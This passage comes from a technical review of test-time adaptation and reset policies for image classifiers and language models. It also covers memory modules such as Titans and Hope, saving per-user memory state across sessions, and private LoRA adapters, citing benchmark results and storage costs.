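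The timing and the choice of layers both contributed. With ROID, a different method that keeps blending the adapted weights with the originals, the complete system scored 21.36% on a hard stream. Replacing the trigger with the best fixed interval lowered this to 17.16%, and resetting all the layers each time lowered it to 15.99%. But always resetting the last half of the layers gave 20.80%, so the formula for r added little.

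The advantage was also smaller with a vision transformer, whose architecture is closer to that of a language model. With this model, ETA scored 23.27% on the hard streams with the timer and 24.45% with adaptive resets. The transformer needed very different settings, including a multiplier of 0.1 instead of 20 in step 5, so an operator can't simply copy the settings from one kind of network to another.

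*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) tracks the running average and standard deviation of the entropy of the model's predictions, and resets the model when the latest value is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average. A variant does the same with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the current prediction differs from a reference distribution. These signals respond to any abrupt change, including a change in the weather, whereas the concentration score detects the symptom of collapse itself. On medium streams of a million images, the entropy trigger raised average accuracy from 41.61% with the timer to 44.20%. Nearly all of the gain came when conditions changed quickly, and in the slowest streams it was only half a percentage point.

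Mishra also tried soft resets, which replace every weight with a blend of its current and original values. These did no better than the timer in the main comparison, although the paper reports 44.3% for them in a separate test. Full resets did better than partial ones in this study but worse in the work of Lim and colleagues. However, the two kinds of partial reset differ, since blending leaves some of the damage in every layer, while resetting the last layers removes all of it where it is probably worst.

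Neither kind of partial reset fully erases what the model learned earlier. The early layers can go through many selective resets and keep what they learned. Lim and colleagues also store averages of the adapted parameters from before each reset and pull important parameters back toward them afterward, so that useful learning survives. This is sensible for a camera exposed to changing weather, but an operator who resets to remove one customer's influence before serving the next would have to restore every layer and clear those averages too.

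### What a full reset costs

Lim and colleagues measured accuracy in the ten batches before and after each of RDumb's resets on the hard streams. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by an average of 4.32 percentage points, and about 40% lowered it, by an average of 11.55 points. The average reset lowered accuracy by roughly two points in the short run, but made up for this by preventing a later collapse. After a harmful reset, the model took 214 batches to regain its earlier accuracy, about a fifth of the interval between resets. Adaptive and selective resets were harmful about as often, but the average loss was 2.50 points and recovery took 32 batches.

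The cost is easiest to see when old conditions return. In one test the researchers cycled through four kinds of damage 20 times and compared accuracy on the first and last visits, using ROID as the base method:

| Reset policy | First visit | 20th visit | Average of all visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reset | 35.32% | 38.02% | 37.96% |
| Every 1,000 batches | 35.60% | 35.75% | 37.18% |
| Adaptive and selective | 35.66% | 42.96% | 41.56% |

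ROID didn't collapse here, so resetting it on a timer only destroyed what it had learned. One cycle takes about 313 batches, and the timer went off about every three cycles. The drops in accuracy came at the same interval when the length and order of the conditions were irregular. Accuracy with the timer fell from 36.91% on the third visit to 34.00% on the fourth, recovered, and fell again on the seventh and tenth, while the model that was never reset stayed near 37%.

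Irregular timing can also remove the timer's advantage on a hard stream. In the standard version of one such stream, each kind of damage lasts a fixed time, and the timer raised ROID's accuracy from 9.63% to 14.03%. When the durations varied at random, ROID scored 16.51% with no reset and 15.99% with the timer. Adaptive resets reached about 21% in both versions. For ETA, which collapses without resets, the timer still raised accuracy from 1.83% to 11.88% on the irregular stream. Before choosing an interval, an operator should therefore test whether the method collapses on a stream as long as the planned deployment. If it doesn't, regular full resets may only reduce accuracy.

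### Alternatives to resetting, and conflicting results

Hoang and colleagues tried to avoid resets. Their method, PeTTA, tracks how far the network's internal representation of each class has moved from the original. As the distance grows, PeTTA slows its updates and pulls the weights more strongly toward their starting values. A separate term in the loss keeps the adapted network's predictions close to those of the unadapted network.

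PeTTA was compared with resets on streams that repeated 20 times and in which pictures of the same class tended to arrive together. One version of the resets restored the weights exactly when the cycle of conditions started again, using information about the timing that no real operator would have.

| Stream | Reset every 1,000 images | Reset at the end of each cycle | PeTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 68.1% | 75.2% | 77.2% |
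| CIFAR-100-C | 63.4% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| DomainNet | 55.7% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| ImageNet-C | 27.2% | 32.4% | 39.5% |

PeTTA won every comparison, beating the well-timed resets by 0.3 to 7.1 points. The first column is a weak test, though. Hoang and colleagues present it as RDumb, but their version resets after 1,000 images, 64 times as often as the original, which resets after 1,000 *batches* of 64 images. ETA needs about 12,500 images to reach its best accuracy, and a method that resets after 1,000 has little chance to adapt. They also built the resets on RoTTA instead of ETA. The well-timed resets are a fairer comparison, but they also use only one underlying method.

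Later studies were less favorable to PeTTA. Lim and colleagues reran it on the benchmark of 7.5-million-image streams. It stayed above the unadapted network at every level, which supports the claim that it resists collapse, but on the medium streams it scored 22.64%, while ETA with the timer scored 39.42%. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested RDumb and PeTTA on five long streams. RDumb averaged 53.3% and PeTTA 46.6% with batches of 64, but they were practically tied with batches of 10. PeTTA did better on the repeated CIFAR-10-C stream at both batch sizes, as its designers had found.

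The reported results differ most on the long benchmark, where Hoang and colleagues report about 36% accuracy for PeTTA and Sójka and colleagues report 13.4%, which is below the unadapted network. The two groups started from different pretrained weights, which may account for some of the gap, but neither paper resolves the disagreement. The results suggest that PeTTA's caution helps when conditions repeat and similar pictures arrive together, but lowers accuracy considerably when conditions keep changing. An operator would have to test both methods on a recording of the real stream.

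CoTTA (2022) spreads the reset out over time by restoring a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every update. Each weight is restored once every 1,000 updates on average, and about 37% of the weights have never been restored after the first 1,000 updates. Restoring a few weights at a time avoids a sudden drop in accuracy, but the restored weights must work alongside thousands of altered ones, and training soon changes them again. Press and colleagues found that CoTTA collapsed on their long streams. Its accuracy on the easy ones was 14.9%, compared with 34.1% for the unadapted network. But when Sójka and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, it scored 52.8%, the highest of any method they tried.

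CoTTA also uses two copies of the network. A "student" trains on labels from a "teacher", whose weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. The average smooths out individual errors but absorbs persistent ones. With the usual setting, the original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates and less than 0.01% after 10,000. Sójka and colleagues froze the teacher at its original weights so that the student's errors could no longer corrupt the labels. This raised the accuracy of AdaContrast, another method of this type, from 2.4% to 23.6% on the long benchmark, but lowered CoTTA's from 52.8% to 35.4% on the repeated ImageNet-C stream. With a teacher that changed very slowly, CoTTA did better than with a frozen one over 20 repetitions but much worse over 100, so anyone who tested only 20 would have chosen the wrong design for a longer deployment.

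Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran Tent and two other methods without resets for 256 batches of damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, and none declined. When noisy pictures came back after 160 batches of other damage, Tent's accuracy on them had risen from 74.37% to 76.37%. But 256 batches is about 0.2% of one stream in the long benchmark, and close to the point where ETA peaked. Guha Majumdar and Saha note that they didn't test longer streams. Their result is good evidence that a short session can do without a reset, but we can infer very little from it about a deployment lasting months.

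The same study shows that adapting when there is no need can reduce accuracy. Across 75 combinations of damage type and severity, Tent improved accuracy by an average of 13.29 points, of which recomputing the normalization values achieved 12.17 without any training. But Tent did worse than the unadapted network in six combinations. All six were mild changes, such as slightly altered brightness, to pictures the network already classified with at least 90% accuracy.

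### Language models that learn from a stream of text

This kind of adaptation has a longer history in language models, where it is called *dynamic evaluation*. As in TTT-E2E, the model takes a gradient step on each passage after predicting it, but it starts from ordinary pretrained weights. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues used it with recurrent networks in 2010. Ben Krause and colleagues later added a term that pulls the weights toward their original values, which amounts to a small reset at every step. In 2019 they applied dynamic evaluation to a transformer and lowered its perplexity on a large set of Wikipedia articles from 18.3 to 16.4.

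The crucial difference from Tent is that a language model reading human writing gets the correct label, the actual next word, after every prediction. If it wrongly expects "deer", the update makes "deer" less likely, so this training can't start the loop that ruins classifiers, in which wrong guesses reinforce themselves. The loop can start when the model learns from text it wrote itself, and the growing damage that Luo and colleagues measured in that situation resembles the classifiers' decline. Whether to reset a language model often therefore depends heavily on whether it learns from human text or its own.

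Models can forget even when they update on correct labels. In 2021 Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues applied dynamic evaluation to news and scientific papers in order of publication. The updates slowed the usual decline in prediction quality on text newer than the training data, but made the models worse at predicting older documents. In 2024 Amal Rannen-Triki and colleagues described the changing weights as a form of memory that extends the context window, and studied how quickly the model adapts and how much computation this takes. As with the recurring image conditions, the value of keeping that memory depends on whether old subjects come back.

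The triggers for resetting transfer less well to language models than the general lesson does. Lim and colleagues and Mishra tested their triggers on image classifiers, and Mishra leaves large foundation models to future work. A sudden preference for a few classes is suspicious in a balanced stream of pictures, but a language model should favor some words, such as "the" in English or a contract's terms when it is helping with that contract. The concentration score also needs a batch of varied inputs. With only four pictures per batch, adaptive resets reached 25.58% accuracy on an easy stream, which is below that of an unadapted network on such streams, and with two they reached 6.46%. A service with one conversation per user has no such batch unless it mixes users, and then one user's update can affect the others.

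A language model that reads human text offers a more direct signal. Before learning from each new passage, the system can compute the loss of both the adapted model and a frozen copy:

benefit = loss of frozen copy − loss of adapted model

If the benefit, averaged over recent passages, falls below zero, the accumulated updates are doing more harm than good on the current text, and the operator can reset. This check requires a second pass through the model, as does the method of Lim and colleagues. It would catch a model that has adapted to the wrong subject, but it would miss changes in behavior that don't show up on the incoming text, such as a change in how the model responds to a dangerous request.

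The signal is also missing when the model learns from its own writing, because no outside text supplies the right next word. The operator would then have to test the adapted model regularly on a large, fixed set of human-written passages.

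## Carrying a memory module from one session to the next

Some models have a separate memory module that stores what they read. An operator could save that module when a user leaves and load it when the same user returns, so that the model keeps what it learned in earlier sessions. Several recent architectures would allow this, but most of their tests stay within a single session.

### The Titans memory module

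Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, built a memory from a small neural network, M, whose weights change as the model reads. As in a TTT layer, the model turns each token into a key and a value, and the loss ℓ is the squared error of the memory's output for that key. The update has two lines:

S(t) = η(t) S(t−1) − θ(t) ∇ℓ(M(t−1); x(t))

M(t) = (1 − α(t)) M(t−1) + S(t)

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient, ∇ℓ, the *surprise*, because it is large when the memory's output is far from the right value. The factor θ sets how much a surprise changes the memory. S is momentum, which keeps changing the weights for a while after a surprising token. Without it, the memory could fail to store useful details that follow a surprise but produce only small gradients. The forgetting gate, α, shrinks the old weights, leaving them unchanged at 0 and erasing them at 1. The model computes all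 three factors from the current token, so it can, for example, drop the momentum when the subject changes.

Each part of the memory improved its score on a test with long texts. The full version scored 92.68%, compared with 87.12% without momentum, 85.60% without forgetting, and 85.34% with a single matrix in place of the network. The memory also found a number hidden in 16,000 tokens 80.2% of the time, compared with 4.4% for an earlier TTT layer.

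The forgetting gate limits how long the memory lasts even if nobody resets it. If α averages 0.001 per token, 37% of a stored trace is left after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. For half of it to survive a 10,000-token session, α would have to average less than 0.00007. The language models in the paper trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens, so training did not reward preserving anything for longer than that.

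Forgetting also differs from a reset, because the gate shrinks the weights toward zero instead of returning them to their learned starting values. A memory that has run for weeks may have lost both its old content and the starting values that let it learn quickly.

### A retrofit and a reimplementation

Pan and Behrouz (2026), in *Titan-Llama*, added memories of this kind to an existing model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In the first four layers they limited attention to the current block of 512 tokens and gave each key-value head, one of the parallel units that attention uses, its own three-layer memory. A learned gate, λ, mixes the two:

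output = λ × (memory output) + (1 − λ) × (attention within the block)

Full attention can be split exactly this way, with λ as the share of attention that falls on older text, but the memory only approximates the older part. Pan and Behrouz froze the original weights and trained 17.23 million new parameters, about 1% of the total, on a billion tokens of web text and then on question-answering data.

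They tested the result on questions about long passages (QuALITY) and long patient records (LongHealth). In a second version, they also limited attention in the later layers:

| Test | Limited attention, no memory | Limited attention with memory | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, first four layers limited | 23.87% | 40.51% | 43.34% |
| LongHealth, first four layers limited | 14.50% | 40.75% | 54.25% |
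| QuALITY, later layers limited too | 26.8% | 35.2% | 43.34% |
| LongHealth, later layers limited too | 15.8% | 32.3% | 54.25% |

The last two rows are the better guide to cross-session use. In the main version, the later layers still have direct access to the whole text. When a user comes back the next day, the old text is gone and anything the model recalls must come from the memory. The second version creates roughly this situation within a single text. The memory still helped there, but the model couldn't reliably retrieve specific facts from earlier blocks.

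Even the main version performed poorly on sequences longer than the 16,000 tokens it was trained on. Its accuracy at retrieving several facts at once fell from 96.5% at 4,000 tokens to 34.5% at 32,000, where the original model scored 83.5%. But it generated each token in about 31% less time than full attention, averaged over three text lengths.

For *Titans Revisited*, an independent group, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), had to write their own version of the original design. No code was public, and the description left several choices open, such as whether predictions come from every chunk of text or only the last. In their small models, the memory clearly helped. On a film-recommendation task, it raised the mean reciprocal rank, a score for how near the top of the list the right film appears, from 0.34 to 0.44. But BERT4Rec, an established method with no memory module, did slightly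 better. In forecasting the temperature of an electrical transformer, the memory beat both rival methods with a squared error of 0.487, though Behrouz and colleagues had reported a lower error of 0.420.

Di Nepi and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to leaving a memory on indefinitely. They froze the rest of the model and kept updating the memory on news articles. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place for 50 passes, then slowly declined. They suggest that the frozen layers, which produce the keys and values, no longer matched the memory as it changed. Another possible reason is that the articles were unrelated, so learning from one would help little with the next. A returning user's conversations might have more in common, so the result doesn't rule out useful learning across sessions, but it shows that continued updates alone don't guarantee it.

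### Hope and blocks that update at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, proposed a design in which memories can last for a range of times instead of being either kept or reset. Their *continuum memory system* is a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates, so that fast blocks adapt to the current passage while slow ones hold information that should last. Their model, Hope, puts a modified Titans memory in front of the chain. As it reads, this memory also learns how to produce its own keys, values, learning rates and forgetting factors. It is much smaller than the chain but has a more complex update rule.

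The number of tokens between updates of block ℓ is

C(ℓ) = C(max) / f(ℓ),

where C(max) is the longest interval in the system and f(ℓ) is the block's frequency. Over each interval the system adds up the block's gradients, each multiplied by a learning rate, and it subtracts the total from the weights at the end. The weights stay fixed in between. An ordinary transformer is the special case with one block that never updates.

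Suppose the longest interval is 4,096 tokens, the three blocks have frequencies of 64, 8 and 1, and a conversation runs to 10,000 tokens:

| Block | Frequency | Tokens between updates | Updates in the conversation | Tokens waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 64 | 64 | 156 | 16 |
| Medium | 8 | 512 | 19 | 272 |
| Slow | 1 | 4,096 | 2 | 1,808 |

If the user mentions an allergy in the first sentence, the fast block can store it after 64 tokens, the medium block after 512 and the slow block after 4,096. By the end of the conversation, the fast block has updated another 155 times and may have lost the allergy, but the slow block has updated only once more. Behrouz and colleagues argue that this makes important knowledge hard to forget, because another block may still hold what one has lost. They add that lost knowledge can return to the faster blocks through their starting values.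 This requires training the starting values, so it can't happen if the operator freezes them at deployment.

A short conversation may end before the slow block updates. If a user always leaves after 3,000 tokens and the system discards the gradients waiting to be applied each time, the slow block never learns from that user, however many times they return.

How long a block keeps what it learned depends on its update rate and on the version of the design, so knowing only that a system "uses Hope" isn't enough to tell what is temporary. In the nested version, each block returns to its starting values when the interval of the next slower block ends. The fast block in the example would restart every 512 tokens and the medium block every 4,096, but the formula gives no restart time for the slow block. In the sequential version, the system learns all the starting values together and no block has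 a built-in restart. A third version runs the blocks side by side and combines their outputs, for example with a learned weighted sum.

To test the design, Behrouz and colleagues converted the feed-forward blocks of two Llama 3 models into a continuum memory system and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then sorted text into categories, such as 77 kinds of banking query, that were introduced in groups over time. Hope was more accurate than the same Llama models using examples in context and than two methods designed to limit forgetting. This shows that the system can learn a series of related tasks, but not that it can remember a person across weeks of unrelated conversations.

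### Tests without a reset

Behrouz and colleagues write in the same paper that what a test-time memory learns does not persist once its context is removed, so the "long-term memory" in Titans lasts only for one input. Other studies have carried memories beyond a single input.

Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, built a memory with 262,144 slots in each layer that uses it. The model reads and updates only eight of them for each token. They fed it long documents in 4,000-token segments without resetting the memory in between. When they froze the memory, the model predicted these documents clearly less well, so it was using what it had stored. Rereading also helped, with several versions finding fewer than 10% of hidden numbers after one reading but more than half after two.

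The memory did much worse when the subject changed. Zhao and Jones gave it four million tokens from each of six fields in turn, including law, medicine and patents. It quickly improved on each field, but later fields often wiped out the gain. The memory had room to spare, so an operator can't rely on unused space to keep old memories safe. Over 32,000 tokens of long documents, the model used only about 30% of the memory's slots, and more than 80% of its accesses went to slots that it used more than once.

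In *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, Jeong (2026) tested memory across sessions directly by measuring how knowledge built up over 30 sessions. The conversations came from LoCoMo, a collection that links each question to the turns containing its answer. The model, Flan-T5-XL, has three billion frozen parameters and saw only the current turn, so anything older had to come from a bank of stored vectors. Unlike the memory in Titans, the bank changes by a fixed rule without gradients, but a deployer faces the same questions with both.

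Jeong compared each model with the same model after setting its memory bank to zero, and measured how much of the possible improvement the bank achieved. With a 64-row bank, the best of six designs achieved 17.9% of that improvement for facts from the last 32 turns and 9.0% for facts from more than 256 turns ago. Three of the designs achieved almost none of it.

Those three did worse than that on the paper's other measure, F1, which scores how well the words of the answer match the correct ones. They scored about 3% to 4% with the bank emptied and almost zero with it full of past conversation. Carrying the memory forward was therefore worse than erasing it, but the recall measure doesn't reflect this because it counts harm as zero. With 640 rows, all six designs beat the original model. In every design, though, the added parts still lowered F1 when the bank was empty, by 2.4 to 4.2 points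 from the original model's 6.4%. A new user would therefore get worse answers at first than someone using the unmodified model.

The gains from memory were also smaller than they look. The best design with a small bank reached an F1 of 11.0% after 30 sessions, but the model without any memory rose from zero to 5.6% over the same period, most likely because the questions changed as more sessions became available to ask about. The advantage from memory was therefore about 5.5 points. Jeong used one model, one dataset and one random seed, and presents the work as a feasibility study.

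*RPMem* (2026) also tests memory across sessions. It replays the histories of ten users who were not in the training data, while a learned gate controls how much of the existing memory to keep or overwrite. It measures the share of an old session's contribution that survives a single new session. Any operator would find this figure useful, because it shows interference before a user notices that something is missing.

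| Work | What the memory was carried across | A returning user? |
|---|---|---|
| Behrouz and colleagues on Titans | One input, up to more than two million tokens | No |
| Pan and Behrouz | One input, up to 128,000 tokens | No |
| Di Nepi and colleagues | Short sequences, and repeated passes over news | No |
| Behrouz and colleagues on Hope | A series of classification tasks, among others | No |
| Zhao and Jones | Segments of long documents, and six fields in turn | No |
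| Jeong | Up to 30 sessions of a conversation | Yes |
| *RPMem* | Successive sessions of users new to the model | Yes |

The two studies that follow a user across sessions don't test Titans or Hope, so no study in this group has shown that either design works across sessions. An operator can also keep all the model's parameters fixed during use and write new content into a separate memory, as in the system *Consolidator* (2026) describes.

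### Saving and reloading the state

To continue exactly where a session stopped, the operator has to save everything that a complete reset would clear. For a system like Hope, the operator also has to save its place in the update schedule.

| What to save | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Current weights of every memory block | The model has forgotten the user |
| Master accumulators, if the system uses them | The first update after reloading can undo the restored memory |
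| Momentum | The most recent updates stay unfinished |
| Waiting gradients or tokens, and each block's place in its schedule | Slow blocks learn less than intended, or nothing |
| The attention cache or queue of recent inputs, if the session continues mid-conversation | The model loses the last few exchanges |
| The exact version of the base weights | Nobody can tell whether the saved state still fits |

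Discarding the momentum between sessions weakens the memory of the most recent tokens. If η is 0.9 and nothing else changes, a surprise has only a tenth of its total effect in the first step and needs 22 steps to reach 90%. For a memory that updates at every token, the loss affects about the last 22 tokens. In Titan-Llama, which updates once per block of 512 tokens, 22 steps would cover more than 11,000 tokens, possibly the whole session. But if the user comes back with a different subject, restoring the momentum pushes the memory in an outdated direction. An operator could avoid both problems by letting the remaining momentum run out before saving.

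*M²AdaptVLA* (2026), a robot-control model with fast weights, suggests a way to check the saved file. Its training splits long demonstrations into segments. At the end of each segment, the system saves the state from just before the last update, along with the camera images that caused it, and repeats that update at the start of the next segment. If the base weights haven't changed, the repeated update should reproduce the original timestamps and queue order exactly, and everything else to within rounding error. A deployer could run the same check on the last chunk of a conversation, which would immediately reveal a missing accumulator or a misplaced counter.

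The file can take up a few megabytes or more than a gigabyte, depending on the design. Calculated from the model's dimensions, the changing weights in Titan-Llama take up about 1.6 megabytes at four bytes per number, or twice that with momentum. Jeong's larger bank takes up about 5 megabytes. Zhao and Jones's memory would need about 1.6 gigabytes per user in a model with three such layers. Their code also keeps only one copy for all the sequences in a batch, so an operator would first have to change it to keep a separate copy for each user.

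A saved memory module can load correctly and still work badly if the model was always trained from fixed starting values. Brief extra training helped Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's recurrent models handle inherited states and might help here too, but none of the experiments on Titans or Hope described above included it.

Replacing the base model can also make a saved memory return the wrong values. The memory stores values under keys, and the base weights determine which key a piece of text gets. Suppose a simple memory with two-number keys holds the value 5 under the key (1, 0), and the new model gives the same text the key (0.6, 0.8). The memory now returns 3 instead of 5. The software reports no error, because the saved matrices still have the right shape.

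*M²AdaptVLA* splits each fast weight into a learned starting value shared by all demonstrations and a change specific to one demonstration. Saving the two separately makes it easier to see and delete what came from a particular user. An operator could also add the old change to the new model's starting value, but this wouldn't fix the keys. The safer choices are to keep serving the user with the old base model, start again with an empty memory, or run the old conversations through the new model. The last option requires keeping the conversations, which some operators adopted a memory module to avoid.

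### When a slow block is never reset

A slow block that carries on from session to session could be called memory or a lasting change to the model. The case for calling it memory is that the block is separate from the base weights and contains what the model learned from a particular stream of text. If the operator kept a copy of the block's starting values, restoring them brings back the original model. Behrouz and colleagues dispute that there is a clear line between memory and a change to the model. In their view, pretraining is itself a form of learning from context, with the entire training set as the context, and a model that keeps learning has no separate training and test phases.

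But Hope's design gives good reasons to call a carried-over update a lasting change. When Behrouz and colleagues converted the Llama models, they used the pretrained feed-forward blocks as starting values, so the blocks that change are those that hold much of the model's general knowledge. For language, these blocks learn from the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Every answer passes through the whole chain of blocks, even if it has nothing to do with what the user said before. An update can therefore alter the model's tone or judgment as easily as it can store a fact such as the user's birthday.

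Even a "slow" block that updates every 4,096 tokens will update about 1,800 times in a year if a person exchanges 20,000 tokens a day with the system, which is as many steps as some fine-tuning runs take. A low learning rate would keep the block close to its starting values, but it would also limit what the block could remember.

For someone deciding how to deploy the system, the case for calling the update a lasting change is stronger. Being able to undo a change doesn't make it temporary, since an operator can also replace the base weights with an older copy. If no reset is scheduled, the update can last indefinitely, and the operator should test and monitor the block as part of the model. The label "memory" is easier to justify when the block runs alongside the others and the operator can switch it off without disturbing them, or when a reset has a fixed date.

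## Keeping an adapter for each user or workplace

A private adapter stores what a model has learned from one person, while all users share the same frozen base weights. The operator can switch off, copy or roll back the adapter without affecting anyone else's model. Each update usually starts from the result of the last one, so the adapter lasts as long as the user's account unless someone schedules a reset.

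### Training an adapter on one person's history

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the base weights.
2. Attach a new adapter and train it on the user's history, such as past questions with the answers the user wrote or approved.
3. Store the adapter under the user's account, with a note of which base model it belongs to.
4. When the user sends a request, load the adapter alongside the base weights and answer.
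5. As new exchanges arrive, train the stored adapter further and save the result as a new version.

Most later work builds on OPPU ("One PEFT Per User"; PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA). In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama-2-7B on each task with other people's data, so that it learned the expected form of outputs such as movie tags and headlines. They then froze it and trained one LoRA adapter for each test user. For each task, they picked the 100 users with the longest histories, which averaged between 56 and 960 past items depending on the task. If a history didn't match the task's format, they trained the adapter to predict the user's writing word by word.

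They compared the adapters with retrieval, which searches the user's history for items similar to the current question and puts them in the prompt. ROUGE-1, in the last three rows, measures how many words the output shares with what the user wrote.

| Task | No personalization | Four retrieved items | Adapter only | Adapter and four retrieved items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which paper an author will cite (accuracy) | 65.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
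| News category (accuracy) | 78.7% | 83.2% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Movie tag (accuracy) | 47.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Product rating (average error in stars, lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| News headline (ROUGE-1) | 18.6 | 19.8 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| Paper title (ROUGE-1) | 47.6 | 49.9 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Tweet (ROUGE-1) | 52.7 | 56.2 | 53.9 | 58.1 |

The adapter alone beat no personalization on all seven tasks, but it beat four retrieved items on only two. Adding the adapter to the retrieved items improved results on all seven, though by very little for headlines. Some of these differences amount to only a few questions, because four of the tasks had between 107 and 123 test questions. On the citation task, retrieval beat the adapter by one question out of 123.

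The adapter's one clear strength was that it depended less on finding the right past example. Tan and colleagues repeated some of the tests with only the 100 past items least similar to each question. With one retrieved item, citation accuracy fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, worse than with no personalization, while the adapter stayed at 68.3%. An adapter seems to learn something general about a person that still applies when no single past item is relevant.

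A user's own adapter can also keep their history private if the training happens on their device. But retrieval sends parts of that history to whoever runs the model, so the combination that scored best loses some of this protection.

### Keeping up with a user who changes

OPPU trains on each user's whole history at once. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people's interests change and that old and new preferences may conflict, but their method does not resolve such conflicts.

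Real users' histories change over time. In *SPRInG*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided the histories of researchers and Amazon reviewers into five consecutive periods. The average meaning of a researcher's abstracts moved 7.1 times as far between the first and last periods as between random samples of the same person's work. For reviews, the ratio was 4.1. Some of this is a change of subject, as when somebody buys a pram instead of a guitar, and Kim and Kim don't assume that every difference reflects a new preference.

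Their system continues from the user's existing adapter, but trains it only on the exchanges that look most informative. Each exchange gets the score

S = −log(p(adapter) / p(base)) + α log p(base),

where p(adapter) and p(base) are the probabilities that the model gives to the user's text with and without the adapter, averaged per token on a logarithmic scale. The first term is high when the adapter predicts the text badly compared with the base model. The second lowers the score of text that the base model finds very unlikely, such as garbled typing. Suppose α is 0.1 and three new reviews arrive:

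| Review | log p(base) | log p(adapter) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's usual style | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Fluent, but unlike the earlier ones | −2.0 | −2.4 | 0.2 |
| Garbled | −6.0 | −6.5 | −0.1 |

The adapter learns from the second review first. Choosing exchanges this way improved results by 8.0% over training on all of them. The system also keeps a small store of texts that the adapter still predicts badly after the update, and retrieves them when relevant. This raised scores by up to 23.2% over the adapter alone. But the score used to choose exchanges doesn't distinguish a lasting change from a one-off. For example, a eulogy by someone who normally writes cheerful reviews would probably rank near the top, because it is fluent and unfamiliar.

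*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) updates each user's private adapter from a stream of exchanges, without training during use. It uses a *hypernetwork*, a network trained to output the weights of another network. It keeps a set of vectors for each user, the user state, which stays the same size however long the history gets. When a new batch of exchanges arrives, the hypernetwork reads it together with the old state, produces a new state and converts that into a LoRA adapter, in one forward pass.

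Before reading each new batch, the hypernetwork mixes the user's old state with the starting state that all users share:

Z(t) = (1 − Λ) Z(0) + Λ Z(t−1)

Here Z(t−1) is the state after the previous update, Z(0) is the shared starting state, and Λ is a gate with values learned in training. The system starts each update from the previous state if Λ is 1 and from the shared starting state if Λ is 0. Values in between act as a partial reset at every update.

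The system also decides when to update. It computes how much worse the personalized model predicts the new exchanges than the base model does, which is the benefit of adaptation with its sign reversed. It normalizes this number, u(t), and adds it to a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + u(t))

An update happens when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.25 and values of 0.10, −0.05, 0.12 and 0.10, the total goes 0.10, 0.05, 0.17, 0.27, and the fourth batch triggers an update on everything waiting. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good predictions doesn't delay the response to a later change. Raising the threshold to 1, which makes updates rarer, lowered ROUGE-1 only from 37.1 to 36.9.

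Xie and colleagues tested WASP on Amazon reviews and scientific abstracts, with 200 test users for each. The model received each user's texts in the order the user wrote them, in batches of at most eight. After each batch, it had to write the user's next texts.

| Method | Reviews (ROUGE-1) | Abstracts (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 27.9 | 39.9 |
| Full history in the prompt | 28.7 | 40.3 |
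| New adapter trained on the full history at each update | 32.6 | 39.2 |
| WASP, first batch only | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| WASP, updated | 33.6 | 40.5 |

WASP's updates improved scores by only 0.7 points on reviews and 0.4 on abstracts. Most of the gain on reviews came from about the first eight texts. On abstracts, putting the full history in the prompt did better than WASP on two other measures of text quality. The stronger argument for WASP is that, with 20,000 tokens of history, retraining an adapter took over 100 times as much computation per update as WASP did.

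Xie and colleagues also built artificial users who like or dislike four genres of film, to see which preferences an update changed. A second batch of ratings confirmed some of these preferences, reversed others and left the rest out. The model then predicted whether the user would like a new film.

| Method | Preference confirmed | Preference reversed | Not mentioned again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 59.9% | 50.3% | 55.2% |
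| New adapter trained on the full history | 78.3% | 51.4% | 64.7% |
| WASP, first batch only | 99.3% | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| WASP, updated | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

The retrained adapter did no better than chance on reversed preferences, most likely because it trained on the old and new ratings together. Tan and colleagues left this conflict between old and new preferences unresolved. WASP's near-perfect scores should be discounted somewhat because its hypernetwork had trained on 96,000 episodes of the same kind, the test involved only two batches, and real people rarely say outright that they have stopped liking something, such as horror films.

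### Storage, and how much of an adapter is personal

The size of a LoRA adapter depends on its rank and on which matrices it covers. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with rank 16 on every linear layer, each matrix adds 16 × (inputs + outputs) parameters:

| Matrices in each layer | Size | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 2 × 131,072 |
| Key and value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 2 × 81,920 |
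| Three feed-forward matrices | 4,096 × 14,336 | 3 × 294,912 |

That makes 1,310,720 parameters per layer and about 42 million over 32 layers. At 16 bits each, they take up 84 megabytes, so a million users need 84 terabytes. Saving Adam's two running averages as well, at 32 bits each, adds 336 megabytes per user and brings the total to 420 terabytes. Keeping old versions for rollback multiplies that total. A large company can afford this much disk space, but adapters also have to fit in a processor's memory while in use. The adapters for a hundred simultaneous users take up 8.4 gigabytes, about half as much as the base model.

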